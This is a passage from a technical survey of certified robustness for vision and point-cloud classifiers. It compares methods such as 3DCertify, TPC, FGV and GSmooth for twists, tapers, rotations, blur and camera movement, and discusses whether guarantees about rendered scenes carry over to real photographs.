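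Suppose a feature lies between −1 and 0.25 at one point, and takes a value b between 0 and 1 at another. The standard upper bound on the maximum is 1, whatever b is. 3DCertify uses 0.25 + 0.75b, which is only 0.4 when b = 0.2, so its bound on the maximum still depends on how the second point moves. The computation needed for this bound grows exponentially with the number of points, so 3DCertify pools up to ten at a time and then pools the results.

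For rotations within 3° about the vertical axis, without partitioning, the share of correctly classified objects that 3DCertify certified rose from 51.1% to 66.7% for point clouds with 256 points, and from 28.1% to 37.1% for those with 1,024.

### A smoothing rule for each kind of movement

*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) applies randomized smoothing to the same problem. As in TSS, the certification rule depends on whether the parameters of two successive transformations add. A twist leaves every height unchanged, so a twist of 5° followed by one of 10° is exactly a twist of 15°. TPC can therefore take a vote over randomly twisted copies and compute the certified radius in degrees with the usual formula. The same holds for shears and for rotations about one fixed axis.

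Tapers don't add up in this way. At height 0.5, two tapers of 0.2 widen the object by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, while a single taper of 0.4 widens it by 1.20. TPC instead adds noise to the points' coordinates and covers the range of tapers with certified ℓ2 balls, as TSS does for rotated images.

Proving that the balls leave no gaps is much easier for point clouds than for images. When the taper changes slightly, each point moves by at most half the change, because its height times its distance from the axis can't exceed one half inside the unit ball. A cloud of 64 points therefore moves an ℓ2 distance of at most √64/2 = 4 times the change. If 101 evenly spaced tapers cover the range from −0.2 to 0.2, no taper is more than 0.002 from a sampled one, so balls of radius 0.008 are enough.

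Rotations about arbitrary axes also need this covering, but in three dimensions instead of one. TPC certified 69.2% of objects for any rotation within 10° and 55.5% within 15°.

The table compares certified accuracy on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-made 3D objects in 40 classes. Both methods used PointNet with 64 points. Lorenz and colleagues reported percentages of the correctly classified objects. Chu and colleagues converted these to percentages of all objects and interpreted the twist sizes, which were printed without a unit, as degrees. The 3DCertify column shows results from its version of DeepG.

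| Change of shape or position | Range | 3DCertify | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | 20° | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | 60° | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Rotations about all three axes | 5° each | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| Shear | 0.03 | 59.8% | 83.4% |
| Twist | 20° | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| Taper | 0.2 | 23.9% | 76.5% |
| Twist, taper and rotation together | 20°, 0.2 and 1° | 4.6% | 63.1% |

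TPC also certified 64.3% of objects for twists within 180°. With CurveNet, a newer network, that figure rose to 86.2%.

### Why the figure for twists rose so much

The rise from 20.3% to 83.8% overstates the advantage of smoothing, because Chu and colleagues trained their networks on objects deformed in the same way as the test objects, while Lorenz and colleagues trained theirs on objects rotated about the vertical axis. TPC's certificates are also probabilistic, with 99.9% confidence.

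Partitioning probably matters even more. Lorenz and colleagues split the rotation ranges in the table into 2° cells, and their results for rotation about the vertical axis are within three percentage points of TPC's. They seem to have left the twist range whole, which can greatly reduce the share of objects certified. For three-axis rotation, they certified 8.7% of correctly classified objects within 1.5° in tests that appear to use undivided ranges, but about 70% within the larger range of 2° when they used 2° cells. A twist has only one parameter, so partitioning its range would take little computation, but they report no such test.

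*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) removed the difference in training by running smoothing on the networks that Lorenz and colleagues had trained. For vertical rotations within 3° and clouds of 1,024 points, smoothing certified 100% of correctly classified objects, compared with 37.1% for 3DCertify. Smoothing therefore has a real advantage on large clouds, at least over 3DCertify without partitioning. It only runs the network and counts votes, so the slack in max pooling doesn't affect its results.

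Smoothing was also faster. On a CPU, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for a rotation range of 1° and 89,000 seconds for 10°, while the smoothing method, 3DeformRS, took about 40 seconds per noise level regardless of the range.

However, Pérez and colleagues tried up to 18 noise levels in this comparison and kept the largest certified radius for each object. Each noise level defines a different smoothed model, so these certificates may not all belong to the same model. Each test also has a 0.1% chance of error, so the chance of at least one error in 18 tests on an object could be as high as 1.8%.

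### Which certificates survive a second deformation?

*DeformRS* adds noise to the parameters of an image warp, and *3DeformRS* does the same for warps of point clouds. Pérez and colleagues argue that the weakness of the image version then disappears, and that a certificate for the parameters is equivalent to one for the point cloud the network receives. This is true for twists, shears, shifts and rotations about one axis, but not in general for tapers, rotations about several axes or affine transformations.

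If the input object is already tapered, the smoothed model tapers it again, and the proof omits the extra term that makes up the difference between 1.20 and 1.21 in the earlier example. TPC's covering method accounts for that difference, so its certificates for tapers are more reliable.

Pérez and colleagues ran a broader set of experiments in 3DeformRS, testing four networks on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, a collection of 2,902 scans of real objects, with 1,024 points per object. PointNet had the largest average certified radius for twists on ModelNet40, at 2.48 (about 142° if the unit is radians, as it is for rotations). It had been trained on randomly rotated objects, which evidently helped with twists too. On the real scans, where PointNet had no such training, the average fell to 0.90, or about 52°.

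### A twist is not a fist

One parameter describes a twist, and none of the deformations in these tests needs more than a dozen. Twists and tapers about one axis only rotate or resize the object's cross-sections, so no combination of them can close a hand or crumple a shirt. None of the three papers tests an ordinary bend.

A simple bend would be easy to add to 3DCertify, which accepts any formula whose second derivatives are continuous in the parameters. If a flat sign folds along a vertical crease, a point at distance x from the crease moves to (x cos θ, x sin θ) as seen from above, where θ is the angle of the fold. This formula meets the condition, as a rotation does. Cloth and organs are harder because they may need hundreds of parameters, which rules out partitioning.

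At the other extreme, every point may move freely. Pérez and colleagues certified this case on ModelNet40 by adding independent noise to all the coordinates. The average certified radius, measured as an ℓ2 norm over the whole cloud, was between 0.07 and 0.10. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, a radius of 0.1 lets each point move by about 0.003, or 0.3% of the radius of the unit ball containing the shape. A 20° twist moves a point halfway up the shape and halfway out from the axis by 0.087. If every point moved that far, the norm would be about 2.8.

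Lorenz and colleagues obtained a larger set with a network trained to be provably robust. Using 2,048 points per object, the network classified 77.4% of objects correctly. 3DCertify certified 94.9% of those correct classifications when every coordinate of every point could change by up to 0.01. This covers any deformation within that limit, including folds and wrinkles, but a movement of about 1% is closer to sensor noise than to a bending object.

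Later papers have mostly continued to study small, independent movements of individual points, and no new certificate for twists or tapers seems to have appeared since 2022. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds on 3DCertify with a tighter bound for pooling. Its method also accepts 3D transformations, but its PointNet results cover only independent point movements.

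*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) certifies predictions against free movement of individual points by splitting each cloud into 32 overlapping smaller clouds and taking a vote. The method groups points by the spatial frequencies at which those points respond most strongly, so that broad shape and fine detail fall into different groups. In the paper's comparison, its certified accuracy stays above zero up to an ℓ2 radius of about 0.12, while ordinary smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02.

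That comparison used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If their clouds also fit in a ball of radius 1, noise this large scatters the points over much of the object. In 2022, Chu and colleagues used smoothing to certify 77.3% of objects at a radius of 0.1, so the new method is not the first for this kind of movement, although Zhou and colleagues believe it is.

Their guarantee also has a gap. The radius limits how many points can switch from one small cloud to another, but points that stay in the same cloud also move, and the formula doesn't account for how sensitive the network is to that movement. A network that changes its label after a tiny movement would break the guarantee, so the certificates need a further assumption about the network.

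"Certified" can also describe a guarantee about something other than deformation. *A Closed-Form Persistence-Landmark Pipeline for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification* (2026) includes a guarantee about the limits of the training data: the trained classifier gives the same label as an ideal one for inputs far enough from the boundary between classes. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) measures robustness with statistical tests and provides no certificates.

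### Points that disappear

All the deformations in 3DCertify, TPC and 3DeformRS move points without adding or removing any. A real scanner records only the surfaces that face it, so when part of an object turns away, its points disappear and points from other surfaces appear.

Suppose a scanner sees the front 180° of an upright object's surface. A 20° twist turns the top by 20°, so at the top a 20° strip goes out of sight and another comes into view. Averaged over the full height, the strip is 10° wide, so the twist would replace about 6% of the points, or 57 out of 1,024.

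The real scans in ScanObjectNN only partly address this. They have gaps where one part of the object hid another from the sensor, so the certificates cover incomplete objects. But Pérez and colleagues deform the recorded points, and the gaps move with them, whereas a new scan of the twisted object would have different gaps.

Other certificates allow points to be added or removed. Zhou and colleagues describe two, PointGuard and PointCert, which classify many small parts of a cloud and take a vote, so a limited number of changed points can't alter the result. A certificate for scanned objects would have to cover both these changes and a deformation of all the remaining points. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) reviews several ways to classify incomplete scans, such as voting over partial clouds, but names only PointGuard as a certified defence.

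Scaling causes a smaller mismatch. The benchmarks centre and scale an object before deforming it, whereas a deployed system would centre and scale it afterwards. A taper can change the object's overall size, so the network would receive a slightly different point cloud from the one the certificate covers.

### Has anyone certified photographs of a deforming object?

Searches have found no certificates that cover an image classifier while a 3D model of a body or face deforms. The searches did not include cloth, organs or jointed objects, so certificates for those may exist. The nearest examples cover changes to a face's appearance but do not use an explicit 3D shape.

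*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) uses an image generator trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. Some of the numbers that control the generator change the smile, and others change the pose. The method lets these numbers vary within limits and verifies whether a classifier still detects glasses correctly. The verified error was up to 20% when the variations were more than 50% larger than the nominal ones.

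This is close to a guarantee for 3D deformation, because a smile changes the shape of the face. But the generator learned from 2D images and has no model of skin or muscle. Nothing ensures that its range of smiles includes every real smile of that size, or that the rest of the face stays the same.

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies smoothing to changes that should preserve a person's identity. The networks withstood most attacks, but their certified accuracy was very low. The paper concludes that stronger attacks could fool them, which doesn't follow, because the proof method may be too weak.

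### What such a certificate would need

The certifier first needs a shape model with a limited range for each parameter. For faces, the 3D Morphable Model has existed for years, and *A 3D Face Modelling Approach for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition* (2016) fits it to photographs. The model describes a face as an average shape plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns, so every point on the surface is linear in the weights and 3DCertify's tangents would be exact. Modelling a jointed body also requires rotations, which the tangents can handle.

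If ten weights may each vary by up to two standard deviations, the allowed range includes a face with all ten at their extremes. That face is more than six standard deviations from the average and probably doesn't resemble any real person. A limit on the combined size of the weights would exclude it.

The next step is to carry the bounds through a renderer. Ji and colleagues have bounded images of scenes whose splats move, but did not test a classifier on those images. Bending makes this harder because, like turning the camera, it can change which splat is in front. The scene must also include the surfaces that bending reveals, and the shading must change as surfaces turn towards or away from the light, which AbstractRender's fixed splat colours don't allow.

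Finally, a network verifier has to prove the label for every abstract image. If each of ten weights needed only four cells, that would make about a million combinations. At the 1.1 seconds per cell that AbstractRender took for the airplane, a single face would take 13 days, or almost 350 years with ten cells per weight.

Smoothing would avoid this growth, but it would have to render many versions of the object for every prediction, as camera motion smoothing does. Fitting a shape model to each photograph could supply the object, but the certificate would then also have to cover errors in the fit.

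Certifying a model against a single fold looks feasible with current tools. If the stop sign folds by up to 30° along a known crease, about 5,300 cells would cover the range and take an hour and a half in total, assuming they are as narrow and as quick to process as those for the airplane. The certificate would hold only for one sign, one crease and one camera position.

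## Can training or network design make these guarantees easier to obtain?

Most of the certificates so far are for networks trained without a certifier in mind. Certified training adds the certifier's bound to the loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, so training favors networks that are easy to bound as well as accurate.

Suppose that over a small range of tilts, a network's score for the correct class, "stop sign", lies between 2.0 and 3.0, and its score for "yield" lies between 1.0 and 2.5. Ordinary training uses only the scores for one picture, perhaps 2.6 and 1.6, which give a loss of 0.31. Certified training uses the lowest score for the correct class, 2.0, and the highest score for the wrong one, 2.5. These give a loss of 0.97, and training changes the weights to reduce it.

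With interval bounds, the width of the range for a neuron's weighted sum is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Training can therefore narrow the bounds by shrinking the weights on pixels that vary a lot. It can also push a ReLU's whole input range below zero, where the output is always 0 and so has zero width. Both changes restrict what the network can compute, which usually lowers its clean accuracy (its accuracy on unchanged images).

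Results for pixel noise show how large this loss can be. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares training methods on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks label well over 90% of photographs correctly. For noise of up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, plain interval training gives 67.5% clean accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy. The paper's method, which combines interval bounds with guidance from a second network trained against attacks, raises these figures to 79.2% and 65.1%. For noise of up to 8 levels, it reaches only 53.7% and 35.8%.

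### Training on small slices of a rotation

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, introduced certified training for rotations, shifts, scaling and shear. Earlier verifiers were too slow for this, because training needs new bounds at every step. The ideal loss would cut the whole range into K cells and average over all of them:

κ · loss(x) + (1 − κ)/K · Σ worst-case loss over cell k,

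where κ sets the weight on clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10 rotations within 10°, their training cells are 0.001° wide, so each photograph would need 20,000 bounds per step. They instead pick one random angle for each batch of pictures and bound only the small cell around it. Over many batches, the random angles cover the range. During training, κ falls from 1 to 0.5 and the cells grow from zero to their full width.

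The verifier FGV computes the bounds quickly because the interpolation weights depend on the angle and the pixel's location but not on the colours in the picture. FGV calculates the range of each weight once and uses it for every picture in the batch. More than 99% of the weights are zero, so it stores only the nonzero ones.

This speed comes with looser bounds. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a 3-by-3 picture changes size by up to 2%. The corner pixel has the value 0.55, and its three neighbours are darker. A weighted average of the four can't exceed 0.55, but FGV's upper bound is 0.57 because it lets all four weights take their highest values at once. FGV's interval is about twice as wide as the true range.

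On CIFAR-10 rotations within 10°, they used FGV to certify the same kind of small network after four kinds of training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified by FGV |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly rotated pictures only | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Rotated pictures with attacks on the pixels | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Rotated pictures with interval bounds for pixel noise | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| Interval bounds for small rotations | 80.5% | 63.2% |

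Training with the geometric bounds lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 percentage points compared with training on rotated pictures alone. Interval training against pixel noise lowered it by over 20 points and yielded fewer certified images, because it trained the network to handle many pictures that no rotation produces.

The loss of accuracy was small partly because the cells are so narrow. Within one training cell, the average pixel varies by less than a tenth of a brightness level. With two parameters, such narrow cells require too much computation. For rotation and shear together, the average pixel range was 33 times as wide, and the network reached 70.1% clean accuracy and 51.0% certified accuracy, even though it had to withstand rotations of only 2°. The trade-off is likely to be worse for camera poses, which have six parameters.

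### Better training or better bounds?

Cohen and colleagues ran FGV and Super-DeepG on the same networks. Super-DeepG encloses each pixel's curve between sloping lines. The networks came from Yang and colleagues and from the DeepG paper, whose networks had been trained to resist attacks on the pixels. The results for rotation are as follows.

| Images and range | Network trained for | Clean accuracy | Certified by FGV | Certified by Super-DeepG |
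|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, within 30° | FGV's bounds | 99.2% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| MNIST, within 30° | Resisting attacks | 98% | 70% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, within 10° | FGV's bounds | 80.5% | 63.2% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10, within 10° | Resisting attacks | 74% | 23% | 65% |

On CIFAR-10, training for FGV raised FGV's certified share by 40 points, while better bounds raised it by 42 points on the other network without any new training. The two approaches give about the same certified accuracy. The difference between 63% and 65% means little because the figures for the attack-trained networks come from only 100 images.

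The table doesn't show that certified training is useless once the bounds are tight. On the FGV-trained networks, Cohen and colleagues chose Super-DeepG's cell size so that its certified share would match FGV's, which let them compare running times. Super-DeepG might have certified more with smaller cells. Nobody has reported the best result for certified training and tight bounds together.

Super-DeepG needed 0.0125° cells to certify 63% of images on the FGV-trained network, but certified 65% on the attack-trained network with 1° cells. Training with extremely narrow cells seems to have made the FGV-trained network easy to bound only over extremely narrow cells.

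When Cohen and colleagues made FGV's cells ten times narrower, from 0.00002° to 0.000002°, the time rose from 44 to 443 seconds per image, but the share of images certified stayed at 23%. In exact arithmetic, shrinking the cells should eventually certify every image that the network labels correctly with some margin at all angles. Rounding may explain why the share didn't rise. Across one of the narrower cells, the position at which a pixel is read moves by less than a millionth of a pixel, which is too little for the usual 32-bit numbers to represent at the edge of the picture. If so, more computing time can't make up for loose bounds on this network.

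On TinyImageNet, geometric training has no clear advantage. The smaller of Yang and colleagues' two networks labels about 26% of images correctly, and FGV certifies 13.1% for rotations within 5°, 15.2% for scalings within 2% and 18.7% for shears within 2%. For their larger network, the certified figures are 17.4%, 21.3% and 25.7%. On the competition network that Cohen and colleagues tested, which had no geometric training, even FGV certified 35% for scaling and 47% for shear. That network is also much more accurate, labelling 59% of its 100 test images correctly. It comes from a different source and may have been trained against pixel noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometric training. It does show that a better network can matter more than a loss designed for one transformation.

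### A steering angle within a few degrees

Yang and colleagues also trained a network to predict the steering angle from photographs of the road, taken from a real driving dataset. The certifier bounds the predicted angle when a photograph is rotated by up to 2°.

| Training | Average error | Average worst-case error | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly rotated pictures | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
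| The same, with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| FGV's bounds in the loss | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout, a common method that switches off random neurons during training, gave the most accurate network, but the bounds on that network's output allowed almost any steering angle. With certified training, the bounds were about 5° wide and the average error was half a degree larger than with dropout. Each picture took about a tenth of a second to certify.

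This is the clearest practical gain from certified training for geometric changes, though it concerns rotation of a flat image. If the whole car rolls, the camera also shifts, which adds parallax. The network's input image is also squeezed more in height than in width, so rotating it isn't quite the same as rolling the camera. A 2° rotation tilts the horizon in the squeezed image as much as a camera roll of about 2.6° would.

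### Blur from a shaking camera

A simpler set of images can make certification easier even for an ordinary network. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) verifies networks against blur from camera shake, general blurring, and sharpening. Each is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, using a small grid of weights called a kernel.

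They use one number, z, to move from no blur (0) to full blur (1). For shake along a diagonal over three pixels, the pixel p with diagonal neighbours q and r becomes

(1 − 2z/3)·p + (z/3)·q + (z/3)·r.

If pixel p is 0.9 and its neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6, its value falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.6 as z rises. Every other pixel also changes linearly with z, so the verifier can represent the set of blurred input images exactly. The kernel becomes an extra linear layer in front of the network, and the verifier has only one variable, z, to divide into smaller ranges.

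This was enough to verify a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, far larger than the networks in the comparison of FGV and Super-DeepG. Brückner and Lomuscio tested 50 CIFAR-10 photographs that the network labelled correctly. For diagonal shake over nine pixels, they verified 46 photographs up to a strength of 0.2 and 17 up to full strength. They found a failure for every other photograph, so these counts are exact for the blur they defined. An earlier method, which let every pixel vary independently over the range of its neighbours' values, verified none of the 50, even for the smallest kernel.

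This kind of kernel describes real camera shake only roughly, because it blurs the whole picture equally. A rolling camera blurs the edges more than the centre, and a shifting camera blurs near objects more than far ones. Intermediate strengths are also unrealistic, since z = 0.5 mixes the sharp picture with a faint copy of the full-length streak, whereas a shorter movement during a real exposure leaves a shorter streak. The certificate covers blur in a picture from one viewpoint, so a change of viewpoint needs a separate guarantee.

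Yang and colleagues' loss needs only a lower and an upper bound for each pixel, so it could work with these kernels too. They name Gaussian blur as a possible use but didn't test it.

### Certified training for a camera that moves

FGV's shortcut should also work for a camera that only rotates, or for one that moves around a flat sign in a known position. In both cases, a homography gives the positions at which the image is sampled. These positions don't depend on the image's content, so they could be calculated once for a whole batch. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Durand and colleagues tried this.

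In scenes with depth, the reading positions differ from scene to scene, so the certifier must compute new bounds for every picture. Yang and colleagues trained with rotation bounds for 90 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs in about nine minutes. AbstractRender took 1.1 seconds per cell for the airplane. At that rate, computing the same number of bounds would take 57 days on one graphics processor. A large company could manage that, but it would also need a 3D scene for every training picture.

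*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* avoids the problem by not bounding the picture. The paper trains a simulated robot arm that acts on pictures from a fixed camera, which may be slightly off its intended pose. A frozen image network reduces each picture to 32 numbers, and a small second network, the only part that is trained and bounded, turns these into the robot's next ten movements.

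To decide how far the 32 numbers may vary, the researchers moved the camera at random in 180 situations and measured how much the numbers changed. They then put a box around the 32 numbers and carried it through the small network as a zonotope, a slanted box that records how quantities vary together. The loss adds a penalty when the range of possible movements is wider than a target. They also replaced some network components with ones that are easier to bound; for example, they used ReLUs instead of smooth activation functions.

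In the main test, the robot had to put a bowl in a drawer and close it. The camera could turn by up to 1° about each of three axes and shift by up to 1 millimetre along each. The table shows how far such a change could move the robot's commands, in the robot's command units, with 99% probability. Each figure is the median of three training runs.

| Training | Largest change in the commands |
|---|---|
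| Imitating demonstrations only | 0.191 |
| Also matching predictions across camera views | 0.201 |
| Also resisting attacks on the 32 numbers | 0.138 |
| Also narrowing the bounds | 0.111 |

All three networks trained on bounds met the requirement to complete the task at least 85% of the time, but one of the three attack-trained networks failed it. Across ten tasks, however, training on bounds produced a policy that met this requirement on only three, and training with altered pictures alone did so on one.

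Unlike the rotation results, these results cover all six pose parameters at once in a scene with depth, but the guarantee is statistical. The researchers tested 200 random starting positions, each with one random camera pose, and used the second-largest change in the commands as the limit. A new random start and pose will stay within such a limit at least 99% of the time, but a rare, especially harmful pose could exceed it.

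A certificate for every pose would need a proof that the 32 numbers always stay inside their box, but the box came from measurements. Even if the numbers did stay inside it, the bounds on the robot's movements were typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack within the box could cause, and more than 500 times as wide for the other training methods. Training on bounds helped greatly, but the bounds are still too loose to replace the statistical limit.

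### Networks that cannot notice a rotation

Some guarantees need neither special training nor a verifier, because the network's design makes them true. Take any classifier f and let r turn a square picture by 90°. The average

F(x) = ¼ · (f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x))

is the same for x and rx, because turning the picture only changes the order of the four terms. F is invariant to quarter turns. If it labels the upright picture correctly, it also labels the other three correctly, so its certified accuracy for these turns equals its clean accuracy. A related design makes the inner layers equivariant, which means that their features turn along with the picture, and removes the orientation only at the end.

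The argument works because quarter turns form a group, meaning that any two combine into another and each can be undone. The transformation must also act exactly on the picture. A quarter turn moves each pixel to another pixel's place, but a turn of 10° requires interpolation, so two such turns don't combine exactly. For such angles, invariance is only approximate, and a certificate would have to bound the difference.

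Camera movements also form a group, but they act on the scene, not the photograph. As with the two vans, one photograph doesn't determine the next, so there is no transformation of the photograph for the network to be invariant to. A camera that only turns comes closer to providing one, because its homographies combine in the same way as its rotations. But each turn pushes part of the picture out of view, and applying the reverse homography to the new picture can't restore that part.

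Invariance can also be too strong a requirement. A network that is invariant to every 1° rotation is also invariant to 180 of them in a row, so it can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. The problem is worse for bending. Small smooth warps, applied one after another, can turn a 1 into a 7, so a digit classifier that was invariant to all of them would be useless. We want a correct label for a limited amount of bending, but limited ranges don't form a group, because two bends within the limit can combine into one that exceeds it.

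Complete point clouds avoid several of these difficulties because rotating them requires no interpolation and hides no surfaces. A network that uses only the distances between points gives the same output for every 3D rotation and shift, apart from rounding, so it doesn't need certificates from 3DCertify or TPC for these movements. The guarantee doesn't cover twists or tapers, which change the distances, or scans that capture different points after the object turns.

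Invariance-aware smoothing, which Jan Schuchardt and Stephan Günnemann introduced in 2022, combines this design with randomized smoothing. Gaussian noise that is equally strong in all directions has the same distribution after a rotation. If rotating the input also leaves the network's output unchanged, the vote over noisy copies has the same outcome for a point cloud and any rotated version of it. A certificate for a ball around the original cloud therefore also covers a ball of the same size around every rotated version.

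Invariance can help a great deal with rigid movement. A 10° rotation can move a cloud of 1,024 points by an ℓ2 distance of about 2.8, far beyond the average radius of at most 0.10 that Pérez and colleagues certified for free movement of points. Rotation does not change an invariant network's output, so the whole radius remains available for noise or small dents.

A twist benefits much less, because rotating the whole object can cancel only the part of the movement that all heights share, and a symmetric twist turns the top and bottom in opposite directions. A 20° twist would still move most points much too far for a radius of 0.10, so certifying it requires a method such as TPC or 3DCertify.

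## Does a guarantee about a modelled scene hold in the real world?

The certificates that Ji and colleagues computed for an airplane cover every picture their renderer can draw from certain camera angles, but a pilot needs a guarantee about the pictures a real camera takes. Let r be the rendered picture at the camera's true pose, x the photograph taken there, h the classifier and y the correct label. The certificate proves that h(r) = y. To conclude that h(x) = y, we must also know that the difference between x and r does not change the classifier's output, and no proof about the renderer can establish that.

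Images of a modelled scene differ from real photographs for many reasons. A scene learned from photographs is blurred or wrong where few photographs were taken. It also keeps the lighting from when they were taken. If the sun is 10% brighter, a pixel of value 0.8 rises by 0.08, or about 20 of 255 brightness levels. Real lenses bend straight lines, and Durand and colleagues have to assume that this distortion is known exactly. Sensors add noise. A pedestrian who was not there when the scene was recorded can change a pixel from bright wall to dark coat.

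### How large a margin would cover the difference?

One way to extend the guarantee to a real photograph is to widen the bounds on every pixel by a margin ε. A certificate for the widened bounds covers the photograph if every pixel is within ε of its value in the rendering.

Measured errors suggest that ε would have to be large. When Kerbl and colleagues introduced Gaussian splatting in 2023, they compared renderings of real scenes with photographs held back from training. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was about 27.2 decibels. This ratio is −10·log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so the typical error is about 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 11 brightness levels. A margin has to cover the largest error in the picture, which is usually several times the typical one. In the certified-training results for pixel noise, the best network reached a certified accuracy of only 35.8% for changes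 of up to 8 levels, without any camera movement.

The error is also too large when measured in the ℓ2 norm. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,072 values, and an error of 0.044 on each gives a distance of 2.4, while the usual radius for deterministic certification is 0.14. Shrinking a photograph to this size averages out part of the error, but probably not enough to bring it within that radius. The held-back photographs also showed the same scene in the same session as the training photographs, so a new day or season would need a larger margin.

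A margin based on measurements can also be too small. When *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* tested its robot arm with new starting positions and camera poses, the 32 numbers that describe each picture stayed inside their measured box in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the training run.

The gap is much smaller if the camera produces simpler pictures. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, estimate a camera's pose from a black-and-white outline of a known flat sign. The outline comes from an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. They build the picture generator directly from the camera's geometry and the sign's shape, so it has no training errors. The bound on the pose error holds while the sign is fully visible,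 the pose stays within a stated region, and the real picture differs from the generated one in at most a set number of pixels. Poses that produce the same picture must also lie close together, which rules out some orientations of a symmetrical sign.

Ladner and colleagues tested a similar margin on 138 real event-camera pictures of a slow-vehicle sign. Their method allowed up to 3,072 pixels, 1% of the picture, to be wrong, and it returned a set of poses that contained the true one every time. They chose the 1% by experiment and assumed that noise never switches off pixels along the sign's edges. If the 138 pictures were independent random draws, the result would show with 95% confidence that the method fails on fewer than 2.2% of such pictures. The guarantee is proven for pictures within the margin, but the evidence that real pictures fall within it comes from a sample.

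### When a network replaces the missing formula

Some changes to a picture have no convenient formula at all. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate, a network that imitates the change, and apply randomized smoothing to it. The surrogate has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ turns the strength θ of the change, such as the amount of blur, into a list of numbers. F₂ turns the picture into a list of the same length, and H turns the sum of the two lists back into a picture.

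Blurring twice is not the same as blurring once by the combined strength, because the surrogate has to encode the blurred picture again. Hao and colleagues therefore add noise in two places: to the strength, with standard deviation σ₁, and to the list that H receives, with standard deviation σ₂. When F₁ is linear, the certified radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M), where M is the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

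D measures how far the second encoding differs from simple addition. If D is zero, this is the ordinary smoothing formula. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and D = 0.2, the radius shrinks by a factor of about 1.4.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The attacks search for the most damaging strength within the certified range.

| Change | Ordinary network, correct under attack | Smoothed network, correct under attack | Smoothed network, certified |
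|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 33.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Defocus blur | 16.6% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Pixelation | 38.2% | 49.2% | 45.3% |

The attack and certification figures are close, so the method leaves few robust images uncertified. For defocus blur, the model does fail on nearly all the images that the method cannot certify. No earlier method in the paper's comparison could certify robustness to any of these three changes.

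Hao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the surrogate's error can reduce the certified radius. If its pictures are always within ε of the true ones in ℓ2 distance, and ε is small enough, the radius for the true change is at least R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. They report results after this correction and consider the loss negligible in practice. But the theorem requires an upper bound ε that holds for every strength in the range, and measuring the surrogate's error on sample pictures only estimates that bound.

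These tests use a program to produce the "true" change, because nobody can retake the CIFAR-10 photographs with a badly focused lens. The guarantee therefore applies to simulated defocus. A real lens blurs near and far objects differently, and the theorem covers that only if someone measures how much the simulated blur differs from the lens's blur.

A surrogate for camera movement would face a stricter limit, because it would have to predict the same side view for the two vans that look identical from the front. If their true side views are a distance of 10 apart, the prediction will be wrong by at least 5 for at least one of them, however long the surrogate is trained.

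In latent-space verification, a generative model defines the changes as well. Such a model describes each picture by a short list of numbers, its latent code, and nearby codes give related pictures. Santa Cruz and colleagues cite several studies that use a generator in place of a camera, so that a verifier can analyse the generator and the controller as one network. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) avoid some of the computation needed to bound a generator by attaching an invertible encoder to the network under test. A verifier can then start from a set of latent codes for changes such as pose or viewpoint.

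These certificates cover the pictures that correspond to the chosen codes. A model trained only on daylight photographs may have no code for the same sign at night. The range of codes is also hard to interpret, because a step of 0.5 in a latent code doesn't correspond to a fixed number of degrees or metres, whereas a range of camera poses is measured in those units.

### What does a statistical guarantee promise?

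Engineers can avoid the renderer by testing on real pictures and reporting a statistical result. Conformal prediction is a popular method. Engineers compute a score for each of m test cases, such as how far a camera shift moved a robot's commands, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a miss rate of at most ε, the limit is the score at position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. A new case then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any network and any shape of distribution, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

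*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic guarantees from ordinary deterministic certificates. A deterministic method finds a set that contains the network's output for every input in the stated set. A probabilistic method chooses a distribution over those inputs and finds a set that contains the output for most inputs drawn from it.

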